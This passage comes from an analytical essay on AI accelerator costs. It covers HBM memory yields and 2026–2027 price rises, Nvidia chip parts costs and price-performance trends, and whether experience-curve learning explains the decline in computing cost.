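| 1 July 2026 | Samsung, HBM4E | Above 70% | Press report of internal tests |
| 21 July 2026 | Samsung, HBM4 | About 70% | Press estimate |
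| 10 August 2026 | Samsung, HBM4 | Close to 80% | Press estimate |
| October 2026 | SK Hynix, HBM4 | Nearing the maturity of HBM3E | Company statement |

It is unclear which losses the 70% yield for HBM4 includes. If it covers only stacking, each bonding step succeeds about 97.1% of the time. If it also includes the 20% of DRAM dies that fail, stacking alone has a yield of 87.5%, or 98.9% per step. Bonds fail more than twice as often in the first case as in the second.

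Yield appears to rise within a generation. Samsung announced its first mass-production shipments of HBM4 on 12 February 2026, The Asia Business Daily reported. Wang describes the yield in August as sharply higher than at the start of mass production. 권 credits several months of production experience and the high yield of the underlying DRAM. The apparent jump from 70% to 80% in three weeks may only reflect two different guesses. If the jump was real, it lowered the cost of a working stack by 12.5%. As with TSMC's defect densities, these figures cannot separate the effect of volume from that of time.

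There is weaker evidence that yield drops at the start of each generation. If SK Hynix's HBM4 was still approaching the maturity of HBM3E in October 2026, its yield must have started lower, as one would expect with a wider interface and a new base die. Samsung may not have had a drop, because its yields were the worst of the three manufacturers in 2025, yet its HBM4 reached 70 to 80% within half a year.

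Samsung's HBM4E yield passed 70% before mass production. Chen (2026), in *Samsung's HBM4E yield tops 70%*, describes the figure as a result of internal reliability testing, so it is not comparable with the share of working stacks from a production line and may not predict yield in mass production. Wang (2026), in *Samsung faces tougher HBM4E test after HBM4 comeback*, reports that Samsung's semiconductor chief told executives not to treat HBM4 as proof of a full recovery and warned them that the next generation will be harder to make at scale.

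The ranking of the makers is more informative than any of the percentages because it suggests that a maker's cumulative volume mattered less than whether its engineers found a good design for the current product. Samsung had the lowest HBM yields in 2025 despite decades as one of the largest DRAM producers. Micron never sold standard HBM3 but entered with a competitive HBM3E after concentrating on its vias and power supply. SK Hynix increased the number of power vias in HBM3E almost sixfold, which reduced one of the voltage losses inside the stack by up to 75%. These cases fit Irwin and Klenow's finding that learning carries over only weakly from one DRAM generation to the next.

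### What buyers pay for a gigabyte

Ordinary DRAM has one of the longest price records of any industrial product. Stanford's *Memory Prices* continues a dataset that the computer scientist John McCallum began, and lists the lowest retail price per gigabyte back to 1957. In the DRAM series that Lafond, Bailey and colleagues used, prices fell by an average of about 36% a year, a rate that leaves roughly 1% of the starting price after ten years.

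High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has no open market against which to check published prices. Stanford warns that these prices are sparse estimates by analysts, and that manufacturers sell HBM only to accelerator makers, under confidential contracts.

The estimates below are converted to dollars per gigabyte, assuming 36 gigabytes in a 12-layer stack. DIGITIMES gave prices for SK Hynix in late 2025, and Parameter relayed a report of Samsung's asking price in February 2026. 박 (2026), in *HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다*, reports what the investment bank Cantor heard at a trade event. 信報's *三星新一代HBM4報價 較現行旗艦晶片高逾2倍* cites a Korean newspaper on Samsung's offer for 2027, and Hart cites the Korea Economic Daily on the price of an HBM4 stack. Sean (2026) reports TrendForce's averages in *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*.

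| Reported | Product | Price per gigabyte | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | SK Hynix HBM3E, 12 layers | About $10 | DIGITIMES |
| November 2025 | SK Hynix HBM4 for 2026 | About $15 | DIGITIMES |
| February 2026 | Samsung HBM4, asking price | About $19 | Parameter |
| August 2026 | SK Hynix HBM4 | $32 for Nvidia, $36 for Broadcom, $40 for AMD | 박 |
| October 2026 | Samsung HBM3E | About $12 | 信報 |
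| October 2026 | Samsung HBM4 for 2027 | $36 to $39 | 信報 |
| October 2026 | HBM4 stack, 2026 and 2027 | $17, then $36 | Hart |
| November 2026 | Average of all HBM, 2026 and 2027 | $13, then $30 | Sean |

Reports conflict on whether prices had been settled. Cantor heard in early August that SK Hynix had sold out for 2027 and settled its HBM4 prices. A week after Cantor's note, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) still described the 2027 talks as stalled. Other rumours had put Nvidia's price at $20 to $23 a gigabyte.

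The trend in HBM prices also depends on the unit. SK Hynix's price per gigabyte rose by more than half from HBM3E to HBM4. But an HBM3E stack in Nvidia's Blackwell chips delivers about 1 terabyte per second, and an HBM4 stack delivers about 2, so the price per terabyte per second fell by around 20%, from $350 to $275. Bandwidth often limits how fast an accelerator can run a language model, so an analyst could reasonably report either figure.

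### The price rise of 2026 and 2027

If volume lowers cost, HBM should have become much cheaper to make. Micron's estimates, listed by Silicon Almanac, show the HBM market growing from about $4 billion in 2023 to $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. Hart gives an estimate of $54.6 billion for 2026. On those figures, 2026 sales roughly doubled cumulative sales since 2023. Revenue is only a proxy for volume, but the 2026 estimate is plausible. TrendForce (2025) forecast shipments of more than 30 billion gigabits that year, which would bring in about $50 billion at the average price in the table.

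Economists have typically found that the unit cost of chips falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. Yet TrendForce expected the average price of HBM to rise by 121% in 2027. *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토* (박, 2026) reports that the firm attributed the increase to a shortage of capacity, the time it takes to raise yields on new products, and a shift in sales toward the more expensive HBM4.

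The shift in sales toward HBM4 explains only a small part of the forecast price rise. According to 이데일리's *삼성전자, 내년 HBM 가격 2배 뛴다…D램 공급 부족 장기화* (2026), analysts expected HBM4 to grow from 40% to 80% of Samsung's HBM revenue. If HBM3E stayed at $12 a gigabyte and HBM4 at $16, that shift would raise the average price from $13.33 to $15, or about 12%. With HBM4 at Samsung's asking price of $19, the increase would be just over 20%. Most of the forecast rise must therefore come from higher prices for the same products, as the Korea Economic Daily also reported. In its figures, as relayed by Hart, the price of the same 12-layer, 36-gigabyte HBM4 stack rises from about $600 in 2026 to $1,300 in 2027.

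Higher production cost cannot explain most of that increase either. Parameter cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that HBM4 had an operating margin of 50 to 60% when Samsung was asking $700 a stack, which implies that Samsung's costs, including research, were $280 to $350 a stack. Even if those costs doubled in a year, which is unlikely for an unchanged product whose yield is rising, the increase in cost would account for at most half of a $700 price increase. SK Hynix's accounts are consistent with large margins across its memory business. Silicon Almanac reports that the company had an operating margin of 80% in the third quarter of 2026.

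### Why ordinary DRAM sets the price of HBM

HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same wafers, and in 2026 ordinary DRAM became the more lucrative of the two. In January, S&P Global (2026) reported a consensus forecast that Samsung's revenue per bit from ordinary DRAM would rise by 116% that year, with much smaller gains for HBM. DRAMeXchange calculates that a wafer of DDR5 server memory earned more than a wafer of HBM from the first quarter onward. HBM prices did not keep up because the three makers set them in annual contracts.

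Suppose a gigabyte of HBM uses three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, and ignore the cost of stacking. If ordinary DRAM sells for $3 a gigabyte, HBM has to sell for $9 to earn as much per wafer. If ordinary DRAM rises to $8, HBM has to sell for $24, although neither product costs any more to make. The makers appear to have bargained on this basis. TrendForce's *HBM 2027 Contract Talks Stalled as Prices and Demand Surge* (2026) reports that they wanted a wafer of HBM to match the value of a wafer of conventional DRAM. According to Chiang's *DRAM price surge tests South Korean memory makers' HBM4 push* (2026), SK Hynix was reportedly slowing its conversion of production lines to HBM4 in the meantime.

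The $24 is an opportunity cost, because a manufacturer that makes HBM gives up that much revenue from ordinary DRAM. Factory experience does not reduce it. It would disappear if the shortage ended, even if manufacturers had become much worse at stacking.

Customers have also paid Micron large sums in advance. Silicon Almanac reports that the company's long-term liabilities under customer contracts grew from $142 million in August 2025 to $12.9 billion a year later. Buyers do not usually prepay this much when rising costs are a supplier's only problem.

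Irwin and Klenow's method of inferring cost from price would give badly wrong results here because it assumes spare capacity, and the industry had none. Counterpoint Research put SK Hynix's share of HBM revenue at 50% in the second quarter of 2026. With that share and the elasticity of 1.8 that Irwin and Klenow assumed for DRAM, the method puts unit cost at 72% of price. A stack would appear to cost SK Hynix $433 in 2026 and $939 in 2027, as if the company had become less than half as efficient in a year.

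### What did become more expensive to make

Part of the earlier price increase, from HBM3E to HBM4, probably came from higher production costs. Memory makers built the base die themselves up to HBM3E, but SK Hynix now buys it from TSMC. Tiger Brokers quotes an SK Hynix executive who attributed the higher price to better technology and to input costs. SK Hynix's rivals have chosen other ways to make the base die, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix, and Micron's diverging approach to HBM4 base dies* (Wang, 2026).

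TrendForce's price forecasts make it possible to estimate how much the base die matters. The firm expects 8-layer stacks to cost 10 to 20% more per gigabyte than 12-layer ones, because the same base die serves fewer layers. If each DRAM layer adds d to the price and everything else in the stack adds a fixed amount B, then:

(8d + B) / 8 = (1 + x) × (12d + B) / 12

If x is 10%, B equals the price of three DRAM layers, or 20% of the price of a 12-layer stack. If x is 20%, B equals the price of eight layers, or 40%. These shares of price include profit and ignore the better yield of shorter stacks. Still, a fifth or more of the stack's price seems to depend on a part that memory makers had just redesigned and that SK Hynix had also outsourced. Past experience with DRAM would have done little to lower that part's cost.

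However, added complexity does not account for the whole price increase between generations. I-Connect007's *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity, Premium Expected to Exceed 30%* reports that TrendForce expected complexity to add a premium of more than 30%, or more than $105 on a $350 HBM3E stack. According to Tiger Brokers, SK Hynix and Nvidia settled on about $560 for an HBM4 stack, an increase of about $210. By then, the shortage was already strengthening sellers' bargaining position.

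Competition had been pushing prices down only months earlier. In September 2025, TrendForce's *2026 Global HBM* described a price war in HBM3E as Samsung qualified its product with a major customer. Buyers had more bargaining power when Nvidia opened talks for 2026, and the first HBM3E prices in those talks were well below those of 2025, according to TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025). By December, larger orders for accelerators were pushing prices up again. An experience curve fitted to HBM3E prices would have shown rapid learning in the first half of 2025 and none by the end of the year, although manufacturers were making the same product throughout.

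### Whether this refutes an experience curve for HBM

The price increase does not refute an experience curve, because it came mostly from higher margins and the curve describes unit cost. But a believer in Wright's law could dismiss any price increase this way, just as BCG could blame a missing decline on bad management, so the claim needs a test that it could fail.

A suitable test would track the cost of a working gigabyte within one generation, and then across several. Yole Group's *SK Hynix HBM3* provides the kind of data needed. It estimates the cost of each step, from the DRAM wafer to final assembly, based on a teardown of a 16-gigabyte stack from an Nvidia GH200. Similar teardowns of HBM3E and HBM4, with the same assumptions about wages and equipment, could show whether unit cost fell as volume grew. These estimates would still rely on assumed yields, so the test's accuracy would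 depend on how good the yield information was.

On present evidence, an experience curve is plausible within a generation but doubtful across generations. Samsung's HBM4 yield rose during production, which must have lowered the cost of each working stack. From HBM3E to HBM4, however, the silicon needed per gigabyte probably increased and the base die became more expensive, so cost per gigabyte may well have risen while cumulative volume was doubling every year or so. Cost per unit of bandwidth may have fallen, but that improvement came from a design change that doubled the number of connections.

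Within a generation, further yield improvements would reduce costs only modestly. At a yield of 80%, eliminating every failure would cut unit cost by 20%. Based on Samsung's estimated costs, this would save $56 to $70 on a $700 stack, or 8 to 10% of its price. If Samsung passed on the full saving and memory still made up 63% of the parts bill, as it did in late 2025, an accelerator's parts would become 5 or 6% cheaper. Perfect logic and packaging yields would together save about as much. For a $1,300 stack, the same dollar saving would be only 4 or 5% of its price.

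The forecasts for 2027 may also be wrong. TrendForce (2026) cites a projection by the bank UBS of a 79% increase, compared with TrendForce's own 121%. In November 2018 the industry's statistical body predicted that memory revenue would fall by 0.3% the following year, but it fell by 32.6%, according to Silicon Almanac. In November 2026, 이 (2026) reported in *삼성, HBM값 하락 대비 고심...'커스텀 설계'로 수익성 방어키로* that Samsung was already preparing for lower HBM prices by developing custom versions that would be harder for rivals to undercut.

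A sharp fall in price would mislead analysts as easily as the increase. If HBM4 fell from $36 a gigabyte back to $17 while cumulative volume doubled once, a standard regression would give a learning rate above 50%, even if no factory had improved its yield.

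## How much of the past cost decline came from volume

AI companies buy accelerators for the computing they do, so the cost that matters most to them is cost per unit of performance:

cost per unit of performance = cost per chip ÷ performance per chip

If manufacturing experience had driven the decline directly, the cost per chip should have fallen. For Nvidia's recent accelerators it rose.

### Cost per chip and performance per chip

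A fair comparison has to use the same number format for every chip, because halving the number of bits in each number roughly doubles a chip's speed. The table uses 16-bit arithmetic (FP16), which all four chips support, and gives speed in teraflops, or trillions of operations per second. The speeds exclude gains from sparsity, a shortcut that doubles the theoretical speed when half the numbers in a calculation are zero.

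| Chip | Parts cost | Price | FP16 teraflops | Parts cost per teraflop | Price per teraflop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | No public estimate | $15,000 | 312 | – | $48 |
| H100 (2022) | $3,320 | $19,500–34,000 | 989 | $3.36 | $20–34 |
| B200 (2024) | $6,400 | $30,000–45,000 | 2,250 | $2.84 | $13–20 |
| B300 (2025) | $5,900–8,500 | $35,000–55,000 | 2,250 | $2.60–3.80 | $15–24 |

The financial firm Raymond James estimated the H100's parts cost, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Makes Nearly 1,000% Profit on H100 GPUs*. The B200 figure comes from Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, which puts memory at $2,900, packaging at $1,100, packaging failures at about $1,000 and the two logic dies at $900. That leaves about $500 for everything else.

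The B300 figure is a rough extension of the same estimate. Epoch AI assumes that memory costs about $15 a gigabyte and that packaging costs 25 to 40% more for the B300's generation than for the B200. With 288 gigabytes of memory and the same failure rate as the B200, the parts cost about $8,500. They cost about $5,900 if memory is $10 a gigabyte, the price reported for SK Hynix in late 2025, and the packaging yield is 95%.

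Prices are even less certain. The investment manager ARK Invest estimated $15,000 for the A100 and $19,500 for the H100, while Epoch AI's hardware database lists the H100 at $34,000. The upper figures for the two newer chips follow from statistics in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). The lower figure for the B300 comes from a Morgan Stanley estimate of $2.5 million for the 72 GPUs in a rack, reported in Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*.

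The parts cost per teraflop fell by 15% from the H100 to the B200, entirely because performance per chip rose by 128%, while the parts cost per chip rose by 93%. The fall from the H200 to the B200 was 19%. The H200 has the same logic die as the H100, and Epoch AI estimates its parts cost at $3,480.

Even that gain came mostly from using more silicon, not faster silicon. The B200 has twice as much silicon as the H100, in two dies that are each only about 14% faster than the H100's single die. According to *Nvidia B100, B200, GB200* (Patel, Xie and Tseng, 2024), TSMC's first 3-nanometre process had problems, so Nvidia launched a new generation of data-centre GPU without moving to a newer process for the first time.

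The B300 is no faster than the B200 in FP16. SemiAnalysis reports that it has a revised die on the same process and delivers 50% more 4-bit operations per second. Its parts probably cost about as much as the B200's or more, so each FP16 operation may cost more than it did on the B200.

We have no parts cost for the A100 to compare with the H100's. Cheaper manufacturing could have contributed to the cost decline only if the A100's parts cost more than $3,320. That is unlikely, because the A100 used an older process, launched with half as much memory, and had a die almost the same size as the H100's (826 square millimetres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Unveils Its Next-Generation 7nm Ampere A100 GPU for Data Centers*).

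The price per teraflop fell more than the production cost per teraflop. If the H100 sold for $34,000 and the B200 for $35,000, the price per teraflop fell by 55%, mostly because Nvidia's markup over the cost of parts shrank. If the H100 sold for $19,500 instead, the price per teraflop fell by only 21%, mostly because production per teraflop became cheaper. Patel and colleagues put the H100's gross margin above 85%, which implies a price of at least $22,000 if the parts cost $3,320. The H100's actual price was probably between $19,500 and $34,000, in which case a smaller markup still explains a good part of the fall in price per teraflop.

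### Price-performance since 2007

Longer records exist only for prices. Del Sozzo and colleagues collected specifications for 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025, and launch prices for 68 of them. They fitted a steady exponential trend to each measure:

| Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| FP16 performance | 62% |
| Launch price | 15% |
| FP16 performance per dollar | 41% |
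| 32-bit (FP32) performance per dollar | 31% |
| Memory capacity per dollar | 9% |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 8% |

A 41% yearly gain in performance per dollar means the price of an operation falls by 29% a year and halves in about two years. Chip prices rose throughout, and the price of each year's fastest GPU rose faster still, by 23% a year. Memory capacity per dollar took about eight years to double. Since memory is now the largest part of an accelerator's cost, this slow improvement helps explain why parts costs have not fallen with the price of an operation.

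Older series show slower progress. Epoch AI studied 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that FP32 performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or grew by about 33% a year. Its more recent hardware data show growth of about 30%. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute the gap to the choice of chips and circuits. Epoch AI included consumer cards and other makers' devices. It also later analysed tensor cores, the circuits Nvidia added in 2017 to multiply matrices, separately from general-purpose circuits. Del Sozzo and colleagues use whichever circuits are faster, on the grounds that both compete for the same silicon area.

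The study's FP16 trend also includes a one-time gain. Nvidia's GPUs had no FP16 circuits before 2016, so the study uses FP32 speeds for the earlier chips. Adding FP16 circuits and then tensor cores raised FP16 performance by roughly a factor of ten within a few generations. That increase came from chip design rather than from factories learning to make chips more cheaply.

Nvidia's own figures exaggerate the trend much more. In 2024 the company claimed a thousandfold gain over eight years, but it compared 19 teraflops in FP16 on the P100 with 20,000 in 4-bit arithmetic with sparsity on the B200. In FP16 without sparsity, the gain is about 120-fold. Epoch AI's overview of AI chips notes that number formats have little or no room left to shrink.

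Launch prices are the weakest data in all these series. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe a data-centre GPU's launch price as more theoretical than published, because large customers negotiate bulk deals. The performance figures are theoretical maximums. The trends are still reliable enough to show that higher performance per chip accounts for more than all of the improvement in price-performance.

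Volume may still have held costs down, since each chip might have become even more expensive if manufacturers had not gained experience. There are two rough ways to estimate what today's chips would have cost if manufacturers had made fewer of them.

### Counting doublings

One way to estimate volume's contribution is to count how many times cumulative volume doubled and apply a 20% learning rate, which is typical in studies of chip manufacturing. CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging technology, is the best place to try this because AI accelerators use most of its output, which has grown very quickly. TSMC does not disclose CoWoS capacity, but Epoch AI has collected year-end estimates from industry reports.

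The calculation below uses the midpoint of each range and assumes that capacity grew linearly between year-ends and that TSMC used all of it. It also requires the total number of wafers TSMC had packaged since 2012. No estimate is available, so the table assumes 200,000, or about 14 months of output at the late-2023 rate.

| Year-end | Wafers per month | Wafers made that year | Cumulative wafers | Doublings since 2023 | Predicted unit cost |
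|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – | 200,000 | 0 | 100 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 312,000 | 512,000 | 1.4 | 74 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 645,000 | 1.16 million | 2.5 | 57 |
| 2026 (projected) | 90,000–110,000 | 1.02 million | 2.18 million | 3.4 | 46 |

The predicted fall in cost over three years is 54%. It would be 62% if TSMC had made only 100,000 wafers before 2024, and 44% if it had made 400,000. Idle capacity affects the prediction less. If 15% of capacity went unused every year, the predicted fall would be 51%.

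Known yields cannot account for a decline this large. The older CoWoS-S process already had a yield of 95 to 99%, so a perfect yield would have cut costs by at most 5%. Blackwell's CoWoS-L started with a lower yield. The experience curve predicts a 37% fall in cost from the end of 2024 to the end of 2026. Higher yield could cut costs by 34% if it rose from 65%, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, to the 98% that TSMC reported in 2026. From a more typical starting yield of 80%, the same improvement to 98% would cut costs by only 18%.

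The rest would have to come from cheaper processing of each wafer, but no public source confirms that this cost fell by half. TSMC charges more for a CoWoS-L wafer than for a CoWoS-S one, but CoWoS-L is more complicated, so the higher price does not rule out a fall in processing cost.

Extending the prediction to the whole accelerator gives an upper estimate of volume's share. In the two years to the end of 2025, 2.5 doublings at 20% would have cut unit cost by 43%. At the trend that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, the price of an FP16 operation falls by about 50% in two years. Percentage falls multiply, so the share has to be calculated with logarithms:

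share = ln(0.57) / ln(0.50) ≈ 0.8

By this estimate, volume would explain about four-fifths of the improvement. But the estimated parts cost per teraflop fell by only 15% between the H100 and the B200, much less than 43%. If volume caused that entire 15% drop, the learning rate would be about 6% per doubling, close to the 4 to 7% that Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer found for unit costs and contract prices in wartime production after allowing for time.

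The 20% rate cannot be checked against the parts costs, because those costs include memory makers' growing profits and because a B200 is harder to build than an H100. The main reason to believe the rate is that it held for DRAM decades ago.

The number of doublings depends on how much experience is assumed to carry over from earlier products. In the table, each CoWoS-S wafer counts as full experience for CoWoS-L. If CoWoS-L were instead a new product, and TSMC went from 5,000 trial wafers to 640,000 in production, that would be seven doublings and a predicted cost decline of 79%. But the first packages would then have been extremely expensive, so the decline would be weak evidence of whether Blackwell became cheaper than Hopper.

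### Counting only yield gains

The other way is to credit volume only with the savings that visibly came from higher yields. For the B200, Epoch AI estimates that packaging failures added about $1,000 (range $420 to $1,700) to the cost of each working chip. The $1,000 figure implies a packaging yield of about 80%. At 98%, failures would destroy about $80 worth of logic and memory per working chip, and the parts cost would drop from $6,400 to about $5,480.

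That is a saving of 14%, or 6 to 23% across the range for packaging failures. Epoch AI assumes that about 60% of B200 logic dies work, and raising that to 70% would save another $130, or 2% of the parts cost. Higher memory yields would save more, but the memory makers would keep the saving unless they lowered their prices.

If accelerator prices fell in proportion to the cost of parts, a 14% saving on parts would account for about 23% of the two-year decline in the price per operation. But Nvidia doesn't have to pass on the saving that way. If it kept the same dollar profit on a $35,000 chip, the price would fall by less than 3%, which would account for about 4% of the decline.

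This is a lower bound on learning, because a factory can also learn to run its machines faster, use less material or test chips in less time. But it could overstate the effect of volume, because some yield improvements have other causes. For example, the new mask that fixed at least part of Blackwell's early yield problem had little to do with volume.

Yield gains also do not accumulate from one generation to the next. The H100's packaging yield was already above 95% late in its life. If the B200's reaches 98%, it will have recovered from a difficult launch but will be barely higher than the mature H100's. Yield would then account for almost none of the change in cost per operation when the two chips are compared at the same stage.

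### Why the two answers are so far apart

The 20% rate comes mainly from DRAM, where rising yields alone could sustain it for about ten doublings of volume. Yields in advanced packaging had much less room to rise. If yield starts at 80%, eliminating every failure lowers cost by 20%, the same decline the DRAM rate predicts for one doubling. Applying that rate to packaging over further doublings therefore assumes savings that higher yields cannot provide.

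The two methods also treat unexplained savings differently. An experience curve attributes to volume any savings made while output grew, whereas the yield calculation excludes them, even where production experience helped. For example, if TSMC's engineers learned after packaging a million wafers that they could shorten a heating step by a third, the yield calculation would omit the saving because yield would stay the same.

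Nobody outside TSMC knows how large such savings were. The gap between the two estimates is mostly a measure of that ignorance.

### How the choice of unit changes the learning rate

Calculating a learning rate requires a unit of output, and accelerator output can be measured in several. The table compares the parts costs of the H100 and the B200 using five units. The transistor counts are 80 billion for the H100, from ARK Invest, and 208 billion for Blackwell, from TweakTown's *NVIDIA details Blackwell Ultra GB300*. The learning rates are based on an assumed fourfold increase in the cumulative number of chips between the two products. For every other unit, the assumed growth factor for cumulative output is four times the B200-to-H100 ratio of that unit per chip.

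| Unit | H100 | B200 | Change in cost | Implied learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | $3,320 | $6,400 | +93% | –39% |
| Gigabyte of memory | $41.50 | $33.30 | –20% | 6–7% |
| Billion transistors | $41.50 | $30.80 | –26% | 8–9% |
| FP16 teraflop | $3.36 | $2.84 | –15% | 5% |
| Teraflop in the smallest format | $1.66 | $0.64 | –61% | 20% |

The smallest number format is 8-bit for the H100 and 4-bit for the B200. Counting operations in each chip's smallest format gives the familiar 20% learning rate, although the chips, factories and costs are the same in every row. Counting chips gives a negative rate, because the cost per chip rose 39% with each doubling. The result also depends on the starting product. Measured from the H200, which has more memory than the H100, the parts cost per gigabyte rose 35%.

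ARK Invest published the best-known experience curve for accelerators in 2022. It covers five Nvidia chips, from the K80 of 2014 to the H100, and measures them in "relative compute units". One unit is the performance of a K80, so an H100 counts as 587 units. ARK found that cost fell by 37.5% each time the cumulative number of units doubled, or by 48% a year.

ARK manages funds that invest in technology companies, so it gains if investors expect the market for AI hardware to grow. The same article forecasts $1.7 trillion in AI hardware revenue by 2030. It also predicts that K80-level performance, which cost $11,000 in 2014 and $59 in 2022, will cost 5 cents in 2030. If cost falls 37.5% per doubling, this would take about 15 doublings in eight years, compared with about 11 in the previous eight.

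ARK's curve measures what a buyer pays for the chip plus three years of power, cooling and other overhead, so it does not measure manufacturing experience. For the H100, ARK's purchase price alone is almost six times the estimated cost of the parts. SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia made a gross profit of almost $190,000 on each H100 server it sold for $270,000.

The larger problem is that ARK measures volume in compute units, which increase when chips get faster as well as when more are made. ARK's figures imply about 11.2 doublings of compute units in total. From the K80 to the H100, performance per chip rose 587-fold, which is 9.2 doublings. If output grew fairly steadily, the number of chips doubled only about twice in those eight years, and better chips accounted for more than four-fifths of the doublings in volume.

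Over those two doublings, ARK's estimated price of a chip rose from $5,000 to $19,500, roughly doubling each time. A curve of chip price against the number of chips would slope steeply upward. ARK's curve slopes downward because every improvement in performance both lowers the cost per compute unit and raises the number of compute units. The curve for cost per transistor has the same flaw.

Mixing number formats exaggerates progress but barely changes the learning rate. ARK rates the H100 at more than 15 times the A100's performance, but at FP16 it is only 3.2 times as high. Using the lower figure reduces the annual cost decline from 48% to about 37%, but the learning rate only from 37.5% to about 34%, because there are also fewer doublings of cumulative output. The learning rate is therefore a poor test of Wright's law, since even an error this large hardly affects it.

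ARK's data can still be used to estimate how much of the cost decline between 2014 and 2022 came from volume. If the number of chips doubled twice over that period and each doubling lowered unit cost by 20%, volume cut unit cost by 36%. With the H100 rated by its FP16 performance, the cost of a compute unit fell by about 97.5% over the same period. On a logarithmic scale, volume then accounts for about 12% of the decline. This is much less than the four-fifths for 2023 to 2025 because output grew far more slowly in the earlier period, while performance improved just as quickly.

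These estimates put volume's direct share between about 4% and about 80%. The high end requires a learning rate that the parts costs do not support, and it applies only to years of exceptional growth. The low end assumes that Nvidia kept all of its savings. A share between 10% and 25% seems most plausible. Most of the past improvement would then have come from chip design, denser transistors, simpler number formats and changes in Nvidia's margin.

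### A method from solar power

Solar researchers faced the same problem and found a better approach than fitting a curve. In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (2018), Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik wrote an equation for the cost of a solar module in terms of variables such as the module's efficiency, the amount of silicon it uses, the price of silicon, the production yield and the size of the factory. They then calculated how much the change in each variable had contributed to the total decline in cost.

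The difficulty is that variables multiply. If a cost falls from $100 to $25 because two variables each halve, either one could claim the first $50 and leave the other $25. The method avoids this by measuring each change on a logarithmic scale. For a cost that falls from C1 to C2, the contribution of a variable that multiplies the cost by a factor f is:

contribution = (C2 – C1) / (ln C2 – ln C1) × ln f

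In the example, each variable contributes –$37.50, and the contributions add up to the full $75 decline. When a cost has several components, the calculation is done for each one and the results are added.

Kavlak and colleagues then assigned the variables to broader causes and concluded that public and private research and development was the most important cause of the decline between 1980 and 2012. Economies of scale became more important after 2001, contributing almost as much as research. Learning by doing contributed less than either. They still argue that growing markets mattered a great deal, because sales encouraged private research and made larger factories worthwhile.

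No full breakdown of the cost decline appears to exist for AI accelerators, but public figures allow a partial one. Logic cost per operation depends on wafer price, dies per wafer, yield, dies per package and package speed. Between the H100 and the B200, wafer price, die size and yield stayed roughly the same, while the number of dies per package doubled and package speed rose 2.28-fold. Logic cost per FP16 operation therefore fell by about 12%, entirely because each die was somewhat faster, which counts as a gain from research rather than volume.

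Memory cost per operation, by contrast, rose by about 5% at a constant price per gigabyte, because the B200 has 2.4 times as much memory as the H100 but only 2.28 times the FP16 speed. The extra memory per operation is valuable for running large models, but it appears only as a cost in an equation based on arithmetic alone.

A full version would need wafer costs, die and packaging yields, packages per wafer, testing time and factory size for each of several generations, preferably at the same stage of production. It would also need SK Hynix's cost of making memory rather than its prices. Yole Group sells some of this information in *Nvidia H100 Tensor Core GPU*, which includes a manufacturing cost analysis and a comparison with the P100, V100 and A100. A teardown can show the size of a die and the number of layers in a package, but not how many dies or packages the factory discarded, so the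 yields would still be estimates.

The second step would require judgement even with perfect data. A higher packaging yield might be classified as learning by doing or, if it came from a new mask, as research. Larger packages are even harder to classify.

### How learning could matter indirectly

The best argument for giving volume more credit is that the larger packages depended on manufacturing skill as well as design. The calculations so far treat performance per chip as the work of designers, but Nvidia could double the silicon in the B200 only because TSMC had learned to join two large dies and eight stacks of memory without ruining too many packages. Patel and colleagues report that larger silicon interposers were harder to handle, which lowered yields.

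Epoch AI's estimates make it possible to calculate how good the factory had to be. Each attempt to build a B200 package uses $3,800 of logic and memory and, at a yield of 80%, about $880 of packaging work. Adding $500 of other parts, a working chip costs:

C = $4,680 / Y + $500

where Y is the packaging yield. To match the H100's parts cost per FP16 operation, a B200 can cost at most about $7,550, which requires a yield of at least 66%. Below that, two H100-sized dies in one package would be a more expensive way to compute than the H100 itself. Epoch AI's range for the actual yield starts at 65%, so Blackwell may have begun close to the point where it made no sense on cost alone.

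On this view, learning reduces the cost of a fixed product and also makes previously impossible designs affordable. This second benefit appears in the statistics as higher performance per chip. A yield calculation for the B200 would exclude it because the calculation starts from a design that already exists.

The history of HBM supports the argument. Nvidia first used HBM in a data-centre GPU in 2016, in the P100, which relied on the kind of packaging that TSMC had developed with Xilinx. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that the P100's memory moved more than 700 gigabytes per second, compared with 333 for the fastest memory in Nvidia's previous generation. Without a way to connect HBM to a processor, later accelerators would have been idle much of the time because data arrived too slowly, however fast their arithmetic.

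It is hard to credit volume with a large share of the cost decline on this evidence, partly because the experience that mattered came from relatively few packages. The market for Xilinx's chips was small, and TSMC solved the worst problems before it had made many of the chips. An experience curve can fit this, since cumulative output doubles many times in the first few thousand units, but it also implies that the next million units lower the cost much less.

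The other difficulty is that putting two dies in one package roughly doubles the cost as well as doubling the performance, so a bigger package does not by itself make computing cheaper. If TSMC had never learned to make such packages, Nvidia could have sold twice as many single-die chips at a similar parts cost per operation. The 15% fall from the H100 to the B200 is therefore roughly the most the larger package can have saved at the chip level, and faster dies explain part of that fall.

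The saving may be larger at the level of the data centre. Two dies in one package exchange data much faster than two separate chips, and a company that needs half as many packages also needs fewer boards, cables and network switches, which are not included in the parts cost of an accelerator. Showing that packaging experience made AI computing much cheaper would require comparing the full cost of systems that deliver the same performance with small packages and with large ones.

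## Whether manufacturing knowledge is lost when output falls

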